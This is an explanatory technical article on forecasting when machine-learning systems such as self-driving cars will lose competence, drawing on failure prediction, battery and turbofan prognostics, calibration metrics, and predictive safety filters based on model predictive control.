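# Predicting an AI system's loss of competence before it leaves its operating envelope

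## The difference between failing now and failing later

Failure prediction means warning, before a failure begins, that a machine will fail or giving the probability that it will, while failure detection means recognising a failure that has already begun. Engineers predict failures in batteries, engines and computer servers, and increasingly in systems that run on machine learning, such as self-driving cars, robot arms and language-model agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

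A self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h in clear air. The lane markings and traffic look like those in the images its software was trained on. A bank of fog too thick for its cameras is about 280 metres ahead, or ten seconds away. A monitor that compares each camera image with the training images correctly raises no alarm, because the car is driving well. But anyone with a weather report could predict that the car will no longer be driving well in ten seconds.

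In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* gives sun glare, fog and dust as examples of the conditions at issue. Tesla's cars had software meant to detect when the cameras degrade and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Even a flawless version could alert the driver only after the cameras had degraded, and at motorway speed the driver might then have very little time left.

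### Operating envelopes and unfamiliar inputs

A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which someone has shown it to perform acceptably. Makers of automated vehicles declare such an envelope in advance and call it the operational design domain (ODD). The industry standard SAE J3016, quoted in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), defines the ODD as the conditions for which the maker designed the system, including weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. The idea has begun to spread to software. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's envelope in terms of the actions it is permitted to take, the subjects it may reason about, and the safety properties that must hold in every run.

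The evidence for safety no longer applies outside the envelope, but the system may keep working for a while without visible trouble. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its operational design domain unnoticed and still steers and brakes normally, but can no longer perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The loss becomes apparent only when another fault makes the manoeuvre necessary.

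An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from the data that a model learned from. Such an input can still lie inside the system's operating envelope, although much research treats an OOD detector as a general alarm for trouble. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate the difference with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe lies outside the car's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but if only a handful of training images contain it, the model may never have learned it, and the sign is OOD for the model.

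An OOD input also doesn't have to cause an error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs from a standard image collection and gave them to a neural network that sorts images into ten classes. The network classified 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, 80.4% at double the brightness and 37.9% at four times the brightness. It is hard to say at what brightness the photographs left the training distribution. A monitor that rejected every photograph at double the brightness would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

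Networks also make errors on ordinary inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated an ideal OOD detector, which flags every image from outside the training distribution and passes all others, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. They first used images of things the network had no class for, which are the easiest case for the detector because the network's answer is always wrong. In most of these experiments, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors because the network had made them on familiar images. It missed more when images were altered by blur, changes in brightness or deliberate attack.

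Real detectors fall well short of that ideal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that common detectors instead measure either how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those of the training data, or how uncertain the network is about which label to choose. A network trained only on cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

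OOD scores have a further limitation for forecasting that better detectors would not remove, because each score describes one input at one moment. The car in clear air gets the score for clear air, whatever the conditions ahead. The same problem arises when engineers search a running system's logs for signs of a coming outage. *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Log-based Failure Prediction* (2023) reports that the messages before a failure typically look normal, and that data collected for detecting anomalies cannot stand in for data on future failures. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot arm's run may look fine just before the arm makes the movement that ruins it, and that from the same position one movement may lead to recovery and another to further error. The risk then depends on what the machine does next, which a description of its present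 state does not include.

### What makes a failure foreseeable

*Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2012) defines online failure prediction as using data gathered while a system runs to identify situations that will probably lead to a failure.

The simplest basis for forecasting a failure is a measurable trend. A program with a memory leak keeps allocating memory without releasing it. If 8 gigabytes remain free and the program leaks a tenth of a gigabyte every hour, the machine will run out in about 80 hours. Such a forecast needs a measurable quantity, a known limit, and a decline that continues at the same rate. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score can serve as the quantity. In gradually thickening mist, the score may rise from image to image, and a self-driving car could extrapolate the rise. The car can't forecast a sharp-edged fog bank this way, because the score doesn't rise before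 the car reaches it.

A model of what comes next can work without any trend in the present readings. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, build one for the ODD itself. The car starts from everything it has observed up to time *t*, written *D*, and computes a probability distribution for the conditions one step later, then uses that distribution to compute the next, and so on for *k* steps. With ten steps of half a second each, the forecast reaches five seconds ahead. The car then adds up the probability of all conditions *G* that lie outside the permitted set 𝒢, and warns the driver if the total passes a threshold *w*:

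$$\Pr(G_{t+k} \notin \mathcal{G} \mid D_t) > w$$

A second, higher threshold triggers a critical warning. The reliability of such a forecast depends on its inputs. In the simplest model that Ríos Insua and colleagues describe, conditions drift at random from one step to the next. If the car applied that model only to the visibility around it, its best forecast for five seconds ahead would be the present visibility with a wider margin of error, and would not include the fog bank. The car needs information about conditions further up the road, for example from a weather service or a vehicle already in the fog.

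The remaining way to predict a failure is to learn what preceded past ones. Salfner describes a method that fits one statistical model to sequences of error messages that preceded failures, and another to sequences that did not. While the system runs, the method calculates which model makes the latest messages more likely, taking into account both their type and the time between them. Nobody has to understand why the pattern leads to failure, but the method needs enough recorded failures to learn from, and a new kind of failure may resemble none of them.

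Some failures come without warning. Salfner notes that an undetected fault may turn directly into a failure. Guérin's network also misread familiar photographs without warning, since each error arose within a single image and nothing led up to it. Ríos Insua and colleagues add a separate alert for conditions that their forecast had rated as very unlikely, but this alert can sound only after the conditions have changed, so it detects the change rather than predicting it. Wider margins may help more. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest preparing a system for conditions somewhat beyond those it is expected to meet. They also suggest a warning when the system reaches the edge of its ODD, though they concede that this edge could be hard to detect.

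### How much warning is enough

Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment the system can no longer cope. (Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, measure it from the underlying fault instead, so it has to cover making the prediction as well as responding to it.) Whether a lead time is long or short depends on what has to happen within it. *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2021) reports warnings between 4 and 159 minutes before failures of a cloud computing system, with a median of 54 minutes, which is usually enough for a technician to step in. Overload gave the shortest warnings, because the method usually recognised it only once the system was congested. *Checkpointing strategies with prediction windows* (2013), which deals with computers that save their work before a predicted crash, concludes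 that a prediction is useless if it leaves too little time to save, and that the crash should then count as unpredicted.

The calculation has a few more terms when a person has to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews a hundred articles on cars that hand control back to their drivers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate control input, which researchers usually identify as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the car reaches its limit. The takeover buffer is the part of the budget left after the takeover time, when the driver steadies the situation, for instance by slowing down or changing lanes.

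A car cannot give a driver more time than it has itself, so the lead time caps the time budget. In Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the budget should exceed the predicted takeover time plus the buffer that the driver needs for a safe manoeuvre. A warning to a person is therefore useful only if

lead time ≥ takeover time + buffer

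where the buffer is the one the person needs, and not simply the seconds that happen to be left over. Suppose that the driver of the car near the fog takes four seconds to respond and needs another five to slow down. With a warning at 280 metres there are ten seconds, and the handover works with one to spare. If the car recognises the fog only at 140 metres, it has five seconds, and the driver takes control one second before the fog. The second warning is just as true as the first and nearly worthless. Nor can designers plan around a typical driver, since mean takeover times in published studies run from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

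A warning can also come too early. Drivers may mistake a request for a false alarm if it comes long before any visible problem, and Liang and colleagues cite research on the risk that drivers then decide not to respond.

If the lead time is too short for a person, the machine needs a fallback, something it does by itself if nobody takes over, such as stopping safely. Cars at SAE Level 4 must always have one. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) explains that such a car has to manage within its ODD without counting on an immediate human response. But a fallback also takes time and some remaining competence. The car that had left its ODD unnoticed could still drive but might no longer have been able to stop safely, and the fog car must begin to brake while its cameras can still find the lane. Even a system with no human in the loop therefore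 needs a forecast, though it can be a shorter one.

### False alarms, ranking and calibration

A predictor errs when it warns of a failure that does not happen (a false alarm) or gives no warning of one that does (a miss). The table shows ten invented drives, six successful and four failed. Before each drive, two predictors each gave a probability of success.

| Drive | Outcome | Predictor A | Predictor B |
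|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | success | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 3 | success | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 4 | success | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 5 | failure | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 6 | success | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | success | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 8 | failure | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 9 | failure | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 10 | failure | 0.61 | 0.15 |

To turn probabilities into warnings, someone has to choose a threshold. If predictor A triggers a warning whenever its number falls below 0.85, it catches the failures of drives 8, 9 and 10, misses drive 5 and raises no false alarm. At a threshold of 0.93 it catches all four failures, at the price of false alarms on drives 6 and 7. Every threshold makes some such trade. (When failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false warnings than true ones. Conformal prediction, a method that sets the threshold from past cases, can limit the error rate if new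 cases resemble the old.)

AUROC measures ranking quality over all thresholds. It is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Predictor A orders 22 of them correctly, but wrongly ranks drive 5 above drives 6 and 7. Its AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues tested a feature-distance detector on a network that had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The detector scored 0.537 at picking out pictures of dogs.

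Predictor B ranks the drives in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.92. The two predictors differ in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Predictor A gives an average chance of success of 0.87, but only 0.60 of the drives succeeded, so it is overconfident by 0.27. Predictor B's average is 0.60, which matches the success rate. Ten drives are far too few to establish calibration, which would take many drives at each stated probability to check, for example, whether nine in ten of those rated 0.9 succeed. A predictor that gave every drive a 0.60 chance would also match the overall success rate, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

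Calibration matters when someone takes the predicted probabilities at face value. Suppose the car hands control to the driver whenever the predictor rates failure as more likely than success. With predictor B, it hands over on drives 8, 9 and 10. With predictor A, it never hands over, and all four failures happen without warning. An engineer who has seen past outcomes can fix this by raising A's threshold to 0.85, but a driver who sees only "72% likely to succeed" cannot make that correction.

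The table doesn't show how early each warning came. If predictor B's warning on drive 9 came two seconds before the fog, but the driver needed nine seconds of warning, drive 9 would count as a miss, and the predictor would have caught two of the four failures.

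## Batteries and engines: estimating the time left before failure

Prognostics is the engineering discipline that forecasts failure from wear. It estimates a component's remaining useful life in hours, flights, or cycles of charge and discharge, depending on what wears the component out. Saxena (2010), in *Prognostics*, a tutorial from NASA's Ames Research Center, sorts the methods by the information they use. Methods that use only records of past failures estimate the life of a typical component. Adding temperature and load gives an estimate for an average component under particular conditions of use. A forecast for a particular battery or engine also requires measurements of its deterioration.

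### From a measurement to a forecast

Such a forecast needs a health indicator, which is a quantity that worsens as the component wears, and a failure threshold. For a rechargeable battery, the indicator can be capacity, the charge that a full battery can deliver, in ampere-hours (Ah). *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance* (Saxena, Celaya and colleagues, 2010) defines the failure threshold as the level of damage beyond which a component is no longer usable, and notes that it is often a cautious limit, reached before the component breaks down completely. For NASA's *Li-ion Battery Aging Datasets*, researchers repeatedly charged and discharged commercial lithium-ion cells, draining some of them below the manufacturer's recommended voltage to age them faster. They ended each experiment when the capacity had faded by 30%, from 2.0 Ah to 1.4 Ah. A battery at 1.4 Ah still works,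 but it counts as failed because somebody decided that this capacity was too low.

The estimate also requires a model of how the indicator declines. Suppose a battery of this kind loses between 0.004 and 0.006 Ah per cycle. A new one can lose 0.6 Ah before it reaches the threshold, so it will last between 0.6/0.006 = 100 and 0.6/0.004 = 150 cycles. Once its capacity has fallen to 1.7 Ah, it has 0.3 Ah left to lose, which will take 50 to 75 cycles. The range has narrowed from 50 cycles to 25 because the battery has less capacity left to lose, even though the rate of loss is still just as uncertain.

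Real degradation models include more than a constant rate. In *Modeling Li-ion Battery Capacity Depletion in a Particle Filtering Framework*, Saha and Goebel (2009) model both a single discharge and the battery's fading over its whole life, basing the form of the equations on the processes inside the cell. For a single discharge, Saxena's tutorial starts from an ideal voltage and subtracts the losses from self-discharge, depletion of the reactants and the limited speed at which material moves through the cell. The model then forecasts when the voltage will drop below 2.7 volts. One battery can therefore have two remaining lives, one until it needs recharging and a much longer one until it needs replacing.

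### Updating the forecast with a particle filter

The range of 50 to 75 cycles does not account for how many cycles the battery took to fall to 1.7 Ah. If it took 60, it lost an average of 0.005 Ah per cycle, and the extreme rates of 0.004 and 0.006 look less likely.

A particle filter uses this kind of information as it arrives. It keeps many hypothetical batteries, called particles, each with its own capacity and rate of capacity loss. When a new measurement comes in, the filter runs every particle through the degradation model up to the present and gives more weight to those whose capacity is close to the measured one. Then it replaces the unlikely particles with copies of the likely ones, changing the copies slightly at random so that the collection can follow a battery whose wear speeds up. To make a forecast, the filter runs the particles forward without further measurements until each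 one crosses the threshold. The weighted crossing times form a probability distribution over remaining useful life.

The table shows one round of weighting with only five particles, where a working filter might have hundreds or thousands. All five start at 2.0 Ah with a weight of 20%. After 60 cycles the measured capacity is 1.70 Ah, and the measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.02 Ah. If *d* is the gap between a particle's capacity and the measured one, the new weight is proportional to

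$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

| Loss per cycle (Ah) | Capacity after 60 cycles (Ah) | New weight | Cycles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 1.76 | 0.7% | 90 |
| 0.0045 | 1.73 | 19.4% | 73 |
| 0.0050 | 1.70 | 59.8% | 60 |
| 0.0055 | 1.67 | 19.4% | 49 |
| 0.0060 | 1.64 | 0.7% | 40 |

Two of the particles fall well outside the earlier range of 50 to 75 cycles, because that range was calculated as if the reading of 1.7 Ah were exact. If the battery had lost only 0.004 Ah per cycle, it would really hold 1.76 Ah, and the reading would be off by three standard deviations. The filter gives this possibility less than 1% of the weight.

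Saxena points out that an operator can fix the threshold and use such a distribution to estimate how long a mission the component can survive, or fix the mission's length and estimate its risk. If a mission needs 50 more cycles, the particles with 49 and 40 cycles left will fail before the end, so the risk is about 20%.

That figure holds only if the battery's future use resembles its past use. Saxena and colleagues call prognostics an "acausal" problem because the forecast depends on loads and conditions that haven't occurred yet. Without estimates of these, the algorithm has to assume that present conditions will continue or that changes will make little difference. A battery moved to a job with higher temperatures or heavier loads may not last as long as the table suggests.

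Battery capacity also sometimes recovers for a while, which can make a filter underestimate the rate of wear. If a recovery raised the reading after 60 cycles from 1.70 to 1.73 Ah, the particle with 73 cycles left would get the most weight, and the forecast would overstate the battery's remaining life by 13 cycles. *Particle-Filtering-Based Prognosis Framework for Energy Storage Devices* (Olivares, Cerda Muñoz and colleagues, 2013) presents a filter that detects these recoveries and separates them from the underlying wear, and tests it on data from an accelerated ageing experiment.

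### How early a forecast becomes good enough

An average error is a poor measure of a forecast that changes with every measurement. Early forecasts have less data behind them and further to reach, while errors matter more as failure approaches. Saxena and colleagues therefore propose measures that follow a forecast through time. Their prognostic horizon is

$$PH = t_{EoL} - t_i$$

where *t*<sub>EoL</sub> is the time at which the component really reaches the end of its life and *t*<sub>i</sub> is the first time at which the forecast is good enough. The user decides what is good enough by choosing a tolerance *α*, as a fraction of the component's whole life, and a minimum probability *β* that the forecast must place within that tolerance. Suppose that the battery really fails after 120 cycles and *α* is 10%. The forecast must then place at least *β* of its probability on a failure between cycles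 108 and 132. If it first does so at cycle 40, the prognostic horizon is 80 cycles. This is a lead time with a condition attached, since the clock starts only once the forecast is accurate enough to act on. (A forecast can also drift out of the band again. The cautious choice is then to count from the last time it enters.)

The horizon can depend heavily on the tolerance. Saxena's tutorial compares four algorithms on one dataset. The best had a horizon of 24.46 weeks at a tolerance of either 5% or 10%. Another, a relevance vector machine, had a horizon of 8.46 weeks at 5% and 12.46 weeks at 10%. Someone who needs ten weeks to get a spare part could therefore use the relevance vector machine only by accepting the 10% tolerance.

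Alpha-lambda accuracy is a stricter test, because its tolerance is a fraction of the time truly left and so shrinks as failure approaches. The user chooses a moment with the number *λ*, which runs from 0 at the first forecast, made at time *t*<sub>P</sub>, to 1 at the end of life:

$$t_\lambda = t_P + \lambda\,(t_{EoL} - t_P)$$

The forecast passes if at least *β* of its probability lies within a fraction *α* of the true remaining life at that moment. For the battery, with a first forecast at cycle 0 and a failure at cycle 120, *λ* = 0.5 means cycle 60, when 60 cycles are left. Setting *α* = 20% allows 48 to 72 cycles. The particles with 49 and 60 cycles left fall inside that range and together have 79% of the weight, so the forecast passes if *β* is 50% but fails if *β* is 90%. The particle with 73 cycles left misses by one cycle, which would matter less with more particles. When only 10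 cycles are left, the same tolerance allows 8 to 12, whereas the band for the prognostic horizon is still 24 cycles wide.

Forecasts often get worse just before failure, because damage then develops too fast to model. Whether this matters depends on whether the operator still has time to act. Saxena and colleagues mark the point after which it is too late for any corrective action, and consider later forecasts of little or no practical use. If a battery will fail at cycle 120 and a replacement takes 15 cycles to arrive, forecasts made after cycle 105 can't help anyone order one in time.

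All of these measures require the true end of life, which researchers know only if they let the component fail. Operators outside the laboratory rarely do. An airline that believes a forecast will repair the engine, and then nobody can find out whether the engine would have failed on the predicted date. Saxena and colleagues call this the paradox of prognostics, and it explains why so much of the field's evidence comes from accelerated ageing and simulation.

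### Why overestimating the time left costs more

A forecast can also be late in a different sense, by predicting a later failure date than the actual one. An airline that trusts such a forecast flies the engine past its limit. If the predicted date is too early, the airline loses some of the engine's useful life and pays for a repair sooner than necessary.

NASA wrote this difference into the rules of a competition in 2008. According to NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge*, teams received noisy sensor records from many copies of one machine, each with a different amount of initial wear. The training records ran until failure. The test records stopped some time before it, and the teams had to predict how many cycles were left. The machine was a simulated turbofan, the type of jet engine that most airliners use. If *d* is the predicted number of remaining cycles minus the true number, the penalty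 for each engine is

$$s(d) = \begin{cases} e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0 \\ e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

and the score is the sum over all engines, with zero for a perfect set of predictions. Predicting the failure 20 cycles too early costs 3.7 points, and 20 cycles too late costs 6.4. At 50 cycles the penalties are 46 and 147. One engine with a prediction 50 cycles too late thus costs as much as 23 engines with predictions 20 cycles too late.

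In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues computed several operating margins for each simulated engine, meaning the distances between its current state and various limits. The smallest margin at any moment was the engine's health index, and the engine failed when the index reached zero. The teams were not given the index and had to infer the engine's health from the sensor readings and operating settings.

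Ramasso and Saxena describe the winning methods in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*. The winning team selected seven sensors with consistent trends and combined their readings into a health indicator. It fitted a curve to each training engine's decline, then estimated a new engine's remaining life from the past declines most similar to its own. The team also capped its estimates to reduce the risk of predicting failure later than it would occur. The runner-up used a recurrent neural network, which processes readings in sequence, and capped its estimates at 130 cycles.

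A ceiling on predicted remaining life makes some sense for an engine with no visible damage, since its readings give little indication of whether it will last 150 cycles or 250. It also takes advantage of the scoring rule. The organisers changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final data, partly to expose methods that relied on ceilings. The best score went from 512 on the 218 test engines to 5,636 on the 435 engines of the final round, or from 2.3 to 13 points per engine. The average error of the best-scoring entry rose from 8.7 to 16.2 cycles. Some of the accuracy in the first round probably came from adapting to those particular engines, so a published error figure may understate the error on a different fleet.

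The choice of penalty also changes how entries rank. In the final round, the tenth-placed entry had a smaller mean squared error than the eighth (855 against 1,000) but a worse score. About 65% of its predictions were too late, compared with 48% for the eighth.

Later datasets are closer to airline practice. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) presents simulated data from a small fleet of engines under realistic flight conditions. MathWorks' *Winning a Predictive Maintenance Data Challenge with Engineering Expertise* (2025) describes a competition with data from four commercial jet engines over thousands of flights, in which some sensors were missing and the flights were out of order. Teams had to predict how many flights remained before a turbine workshop visit, a compressor workshop visit and a compressor water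 wash. The scoring again penalized late predictions more than early ones.

### What carries over to AI components

A neural network doesn't wear out. Unless somebody retrains it, its parameters are the same after a million images as after the first. But the sensors that supply its inputs can deteriorate, and the world can become less like the data it was trained on.

Sensor fouling is the more similar of the two to an engine problem, because dirt builds up on a camera lens much as it does on compressor blades between water washes. The health indicator could be the share of the image that dirt obscures, and engineers could find the threshold by testing the network with deliberately dirtied lenses. Suppose the network detects too few pedestrians once dirt obscures 12% of the image. If the figure is now 4% and rises by 0.5 to 1 percentage point per hour of driving, the camera has 8 to 16 hours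 left. Rain that rinses the lens is like a battery's temporary recovery, and a turn onto a gravel road is like a change in future load.

The threshold for dirt on the lens is harder to justify than the battery's 1.4 Ah, however. Dirt over 5% of the image may be harmless on an empty motorway but could hide a child at a crossing. A single threshold has to be low enough for the worst scene in which the car will drive, so it will often trigger cleaning when the car could have carried on safely.

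The other case is data drift, a change over time in the data that a deployed model receives. Suppose a model that flags fraudulent card payments classifies 94% of a balanced test sample correctly, its owner requires 91%, and its accuracy has been falling by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a month. By the battery calculation, it has 10 to 15 months left. But the owner can measure accuracy only once it is clear which payments were fraudulent. If that takes three months, the 94% is the model's accuracy from three months ago, and only 7 to 12 months remain.

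Measurement error also makes a decline hard to detect. With 1,000 checked payments, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, as much as the model loses in three months, so one month's reading isn't enough to tell whether the model is declining. With 20,000 checked payments, the standard error falls to 0.17 points, and a trend becomes visible much sooner. A particle filter could combine the monthly readings as it does for a battery, with accuracy in place of capacity.

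The forecast's accuracy would depend on how steadily the model's accuracy falls, and the battery and engine experiments provide no evidence on that. Chemical and mechanical wear mostly runs in one direction, but drift depends on what customers and fraudsters do. A seasonal change may reverse itself, and a new type of fraud can lower accuracy within a day. The forecast also needs a new starting point whenever somebody retrains the model, just as a repair changes an engine's remaining life.

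Software has one advantage over engines. After replacing a model, its owner can keep running the old version on the same payments without letting it block any. Once it is clear which payments were fraudulent, the owner can see whether and when the old version fell below 91%. The owner can therefore act on the forecast and still check it, which removes much of the paradox of prognostics.

### Failures with no wear before them

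Prognostics depends on damage that grows gradually enough to measure. NASA explains that the engines in its turbofan simulation deteriorated through ordinary use, which made a sudden decline during a flight unlikely, so one set of readings per flight was enough. A bird strike, by contrast, would give no warning in the readings from the previous flight.

Even when damage is gradual, the forecast for an individual engine starts only once the damage is detectable. In the general scheme that Saxena and colleagues set out, forecasting begins only after a separate diagnostic program finds a fault. Until then, fleet-wide statistics can give only the life of a typical engine.

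The self-driving car approaching a fog bank in clear air is like an engine with no detectable fault, because no indicator is falling towards a threshold. Fleet statistics could supply a base rate for how often cars on that road run into fog, and an operator might use it to set a lower speed on autumn mornings. But the operator could not use it to tell whether fog was ten seconds away or absent that day.

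Unanticipated conditions raise a further difficulty, because they have no threshold either. The turbofan's health index was the smallest of several margins, each measured against a limit that engineers already knew. A car could have a similar index that combined the state of its lens, the visibility and the grip of its tyres. But if it met a kind of vehicle that its network couldn't recognise, none of those margins would shrink, and the index would stay high until the car made a mistake.

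## The predictive safety filter: checking whether a safe plan still exists

A self-driving car with clean lenses, sound brakes and a well-trained network can still be about to crash because it no longer has room to stop. Engineers can calculate how much room is left from a model of how the car moves, and a predictive safety filter does this at every control step. Before an AI's command reaches the machine, the filter searches for a plan that begins with that command and still brings the machine to safety. If it finds none, it sends a different command.

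### Planning with a model

The filter builds on model predictive control (MPC), which Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, call probably the most common way to control machines with hard limits. The engineer first describes the machine by its state *x*. For a car on a straight road, that can be its position and speed. The input *u* is whatever the controller can choose, here acceleration or braking. A model *f* gives the state one step later:

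$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))$$

A car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s moves 1.975 metres in one 0.1-second step and slows to 19.5 m/s.

The engineer also sets constraints on the states (the car must stay short of any obstacle) and on the inputs (the car can't brake harder than 5 m/s²), and chooses a horizon of *N* steps. The controller then searches for the sequence of *N* inputs that satisfies the constraints and minimizes an objective, such as a combination of delay, discomfort and energy use. It applies only the first input, then measures the new state and plans all *N* steps again, so that errors from a headwind or a slight slope don't build up.

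A plan can satisfy every constraint through its last step and still end in a state where failure is unavoidable. *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon* (Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas, 2023) calls a state feasible if it meets the constraints now, and viable if some sequence of inputs can keep the machine within them forever. A car five metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s is in a feasible state but not a viable one. Checking viability directly would generally require an infinitely long plan. Designers can instead find some states that are certainly viable and require the plan to end in one of them.

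For a car, the states a plan has to reach can be those in which the car stands still. Some vehicles can't stop, such as the one with a minimum speed in an example by Wiltz and colleagues. If the vehicle's tightest turn has a radius of 10 metres, it can circle forever without getting more than 20 metres from where it started. Every position more than 20 metres from an obstacle is therefore viable, whichever way the vehicle faces, and a plan only has to reach such a position.

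### Checking a proposed command

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use this kind of planning to check commands that come from elsewhere. At step *k*, an AI proposes an input *u*<sub>L</sub>. The filter then solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_L - u_0 \rVert$$

subject to, for every step *i* from 0 to *N* − 1,

$$\begin{aligned}
x_0 &= x(k) \\
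x_{i+1} &= f(x_i, u_i) \\
x_i &\in \mathbb{X}, \quad u_i \in \mathbb{U} \\
(x_i, u_i) &\in \mathbb{Z}_c \\
x_N &\in \mathcal{S}
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is the safe plan whose first input is closest to the AI's. If the AI's own input can begin a safe plan, the filter passes it on unchanged. The plan must start from the measured state, follow the model, and stay within the permitted states 𝕏 and inputs 𝕌. It must also stay within ℤ<sub>c</sub>, the set of state and input combinations for which the engineers trust the model. This set serves as the model's own operating envelope.

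The last line is the terminal condition. 𝒮 is the terminal safe set, and it has a terminal controller, a simple rule that keeps the machine within the constraints forever once it reaches the set. For a car, 𝒮 could be standing still and the rule could be to keep the brakes on. Nothing in the constraints refers to the AI's task, so the same filter works with any AI. It also works with people, and Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest using it to overrule a learner driver.

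The filter applies the first input of its plan and repeats the calculation at the next step. If the calculation then has no solution, the filter falls back on what remains of its last good plan. The full procedure at each step is:

1. Solve the problem with the full horizon *N*. If it has a solution, apply the first input.
2. If it has none, let *j* be the number of steps since the last success. As long as *j* is less than *N*, solve the problem with the shorter horizon *N* − *j* and apply the first input of that plan.
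3. Once *j* reaches *N*, the machine is in the terminal set, so apply the terminal controller.

Suppose *N* is 5 and the full check succeeds at step 10 but fails from step 11. The filter plans over four steps at step 11, three at step 12, two at step 13 and one at step 14, and the terminal controller takes over at step 15. If the full check succeeds again before then, the filter returns to normal.

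### Why one safe plan leads to another

Recursive feasibility means that if the filter's problem has a solution once, it has one at every later step. Engineers usually secure it by choosing an invariant terminal set, one that the machine never leaves under the terminal controller. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) outlines the standard proof, which starts from a solution the filter has already found. The inputs *u*<sub>0</sub> to *u*<sub>*N*−1</sub> in this solution lead through the states *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*N*</sub>, the last of which is in the terminal set.

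1. The filter applies *u*<sub>0</sub>, and the machine arrives at *x*<sub>1</sub>. This assumes that the model is exact and that nothing disturbs the machine.
2. The filter drops *u*<sub>0</sub> and keeps the other inputs, which lead from *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*N*</sub> as before. The states on the way met the constraints one step ago and still meet them, provided that the constraints have not changed.
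3. The plan is now one input short, so the filter appends the terminal controller's input at *x*<sub>*N*</sub>. The machine would end in another state of the terminal set. This assumes that the set is invariant and contains only permitted states, and that the terminal controller uses only permitted inputs.

There is now a full plan of *N* inputs for the next step, and the same argument supplies one for the step after that. This plan may not be the closest to the AI's command, but it shows that a solution exists. The argument also requires an initial plan, but it holds whatever the AI proposes, even if the commands are random.

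If a car plans to brake for four seconds and stop, its plan one time step later is to brake for the remaining 3.9 seconds and stay stopped for 0.1 seconds. But if another car cuts in, the constraints change between time steps, and the second step of the proof fails. A filter can include forecasts of how other cars will move, but its guarantee is then only as reliable as those forecasts.

The 2018 procedure uses only the first two steps of the proof, so its horizon has to shrink when the full check fails, but its terminal set need not be invariant. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's test with a simulated pendulum, the terminal set consisted of the states in which the pendulum was within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving no faster than 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller switched the motor off. A pendulum at the edge of that set may swing out of it, which is safe as long as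 it stays within the permitted angles.

### A car and an obstacle

A car at 20 m/s that brakes at no more than 5 m/s² takes four seconds to stop. From speed *v* with braking *a*, the stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}$$

Suppose an obstacle is 35 metres ahead. A check with a two-second horizon and no terminal condition requires only a plan that avoids the obstacle for the next two seconds. Full braking passes this check, because the car travels only 30 metres in that time. But the car is then still moving at 10 m/s, five metres from the obstacle, and needs ten metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A four-second check that requires the car to be stationary at the end fails immediately, because stopping takes at least 40 metres.

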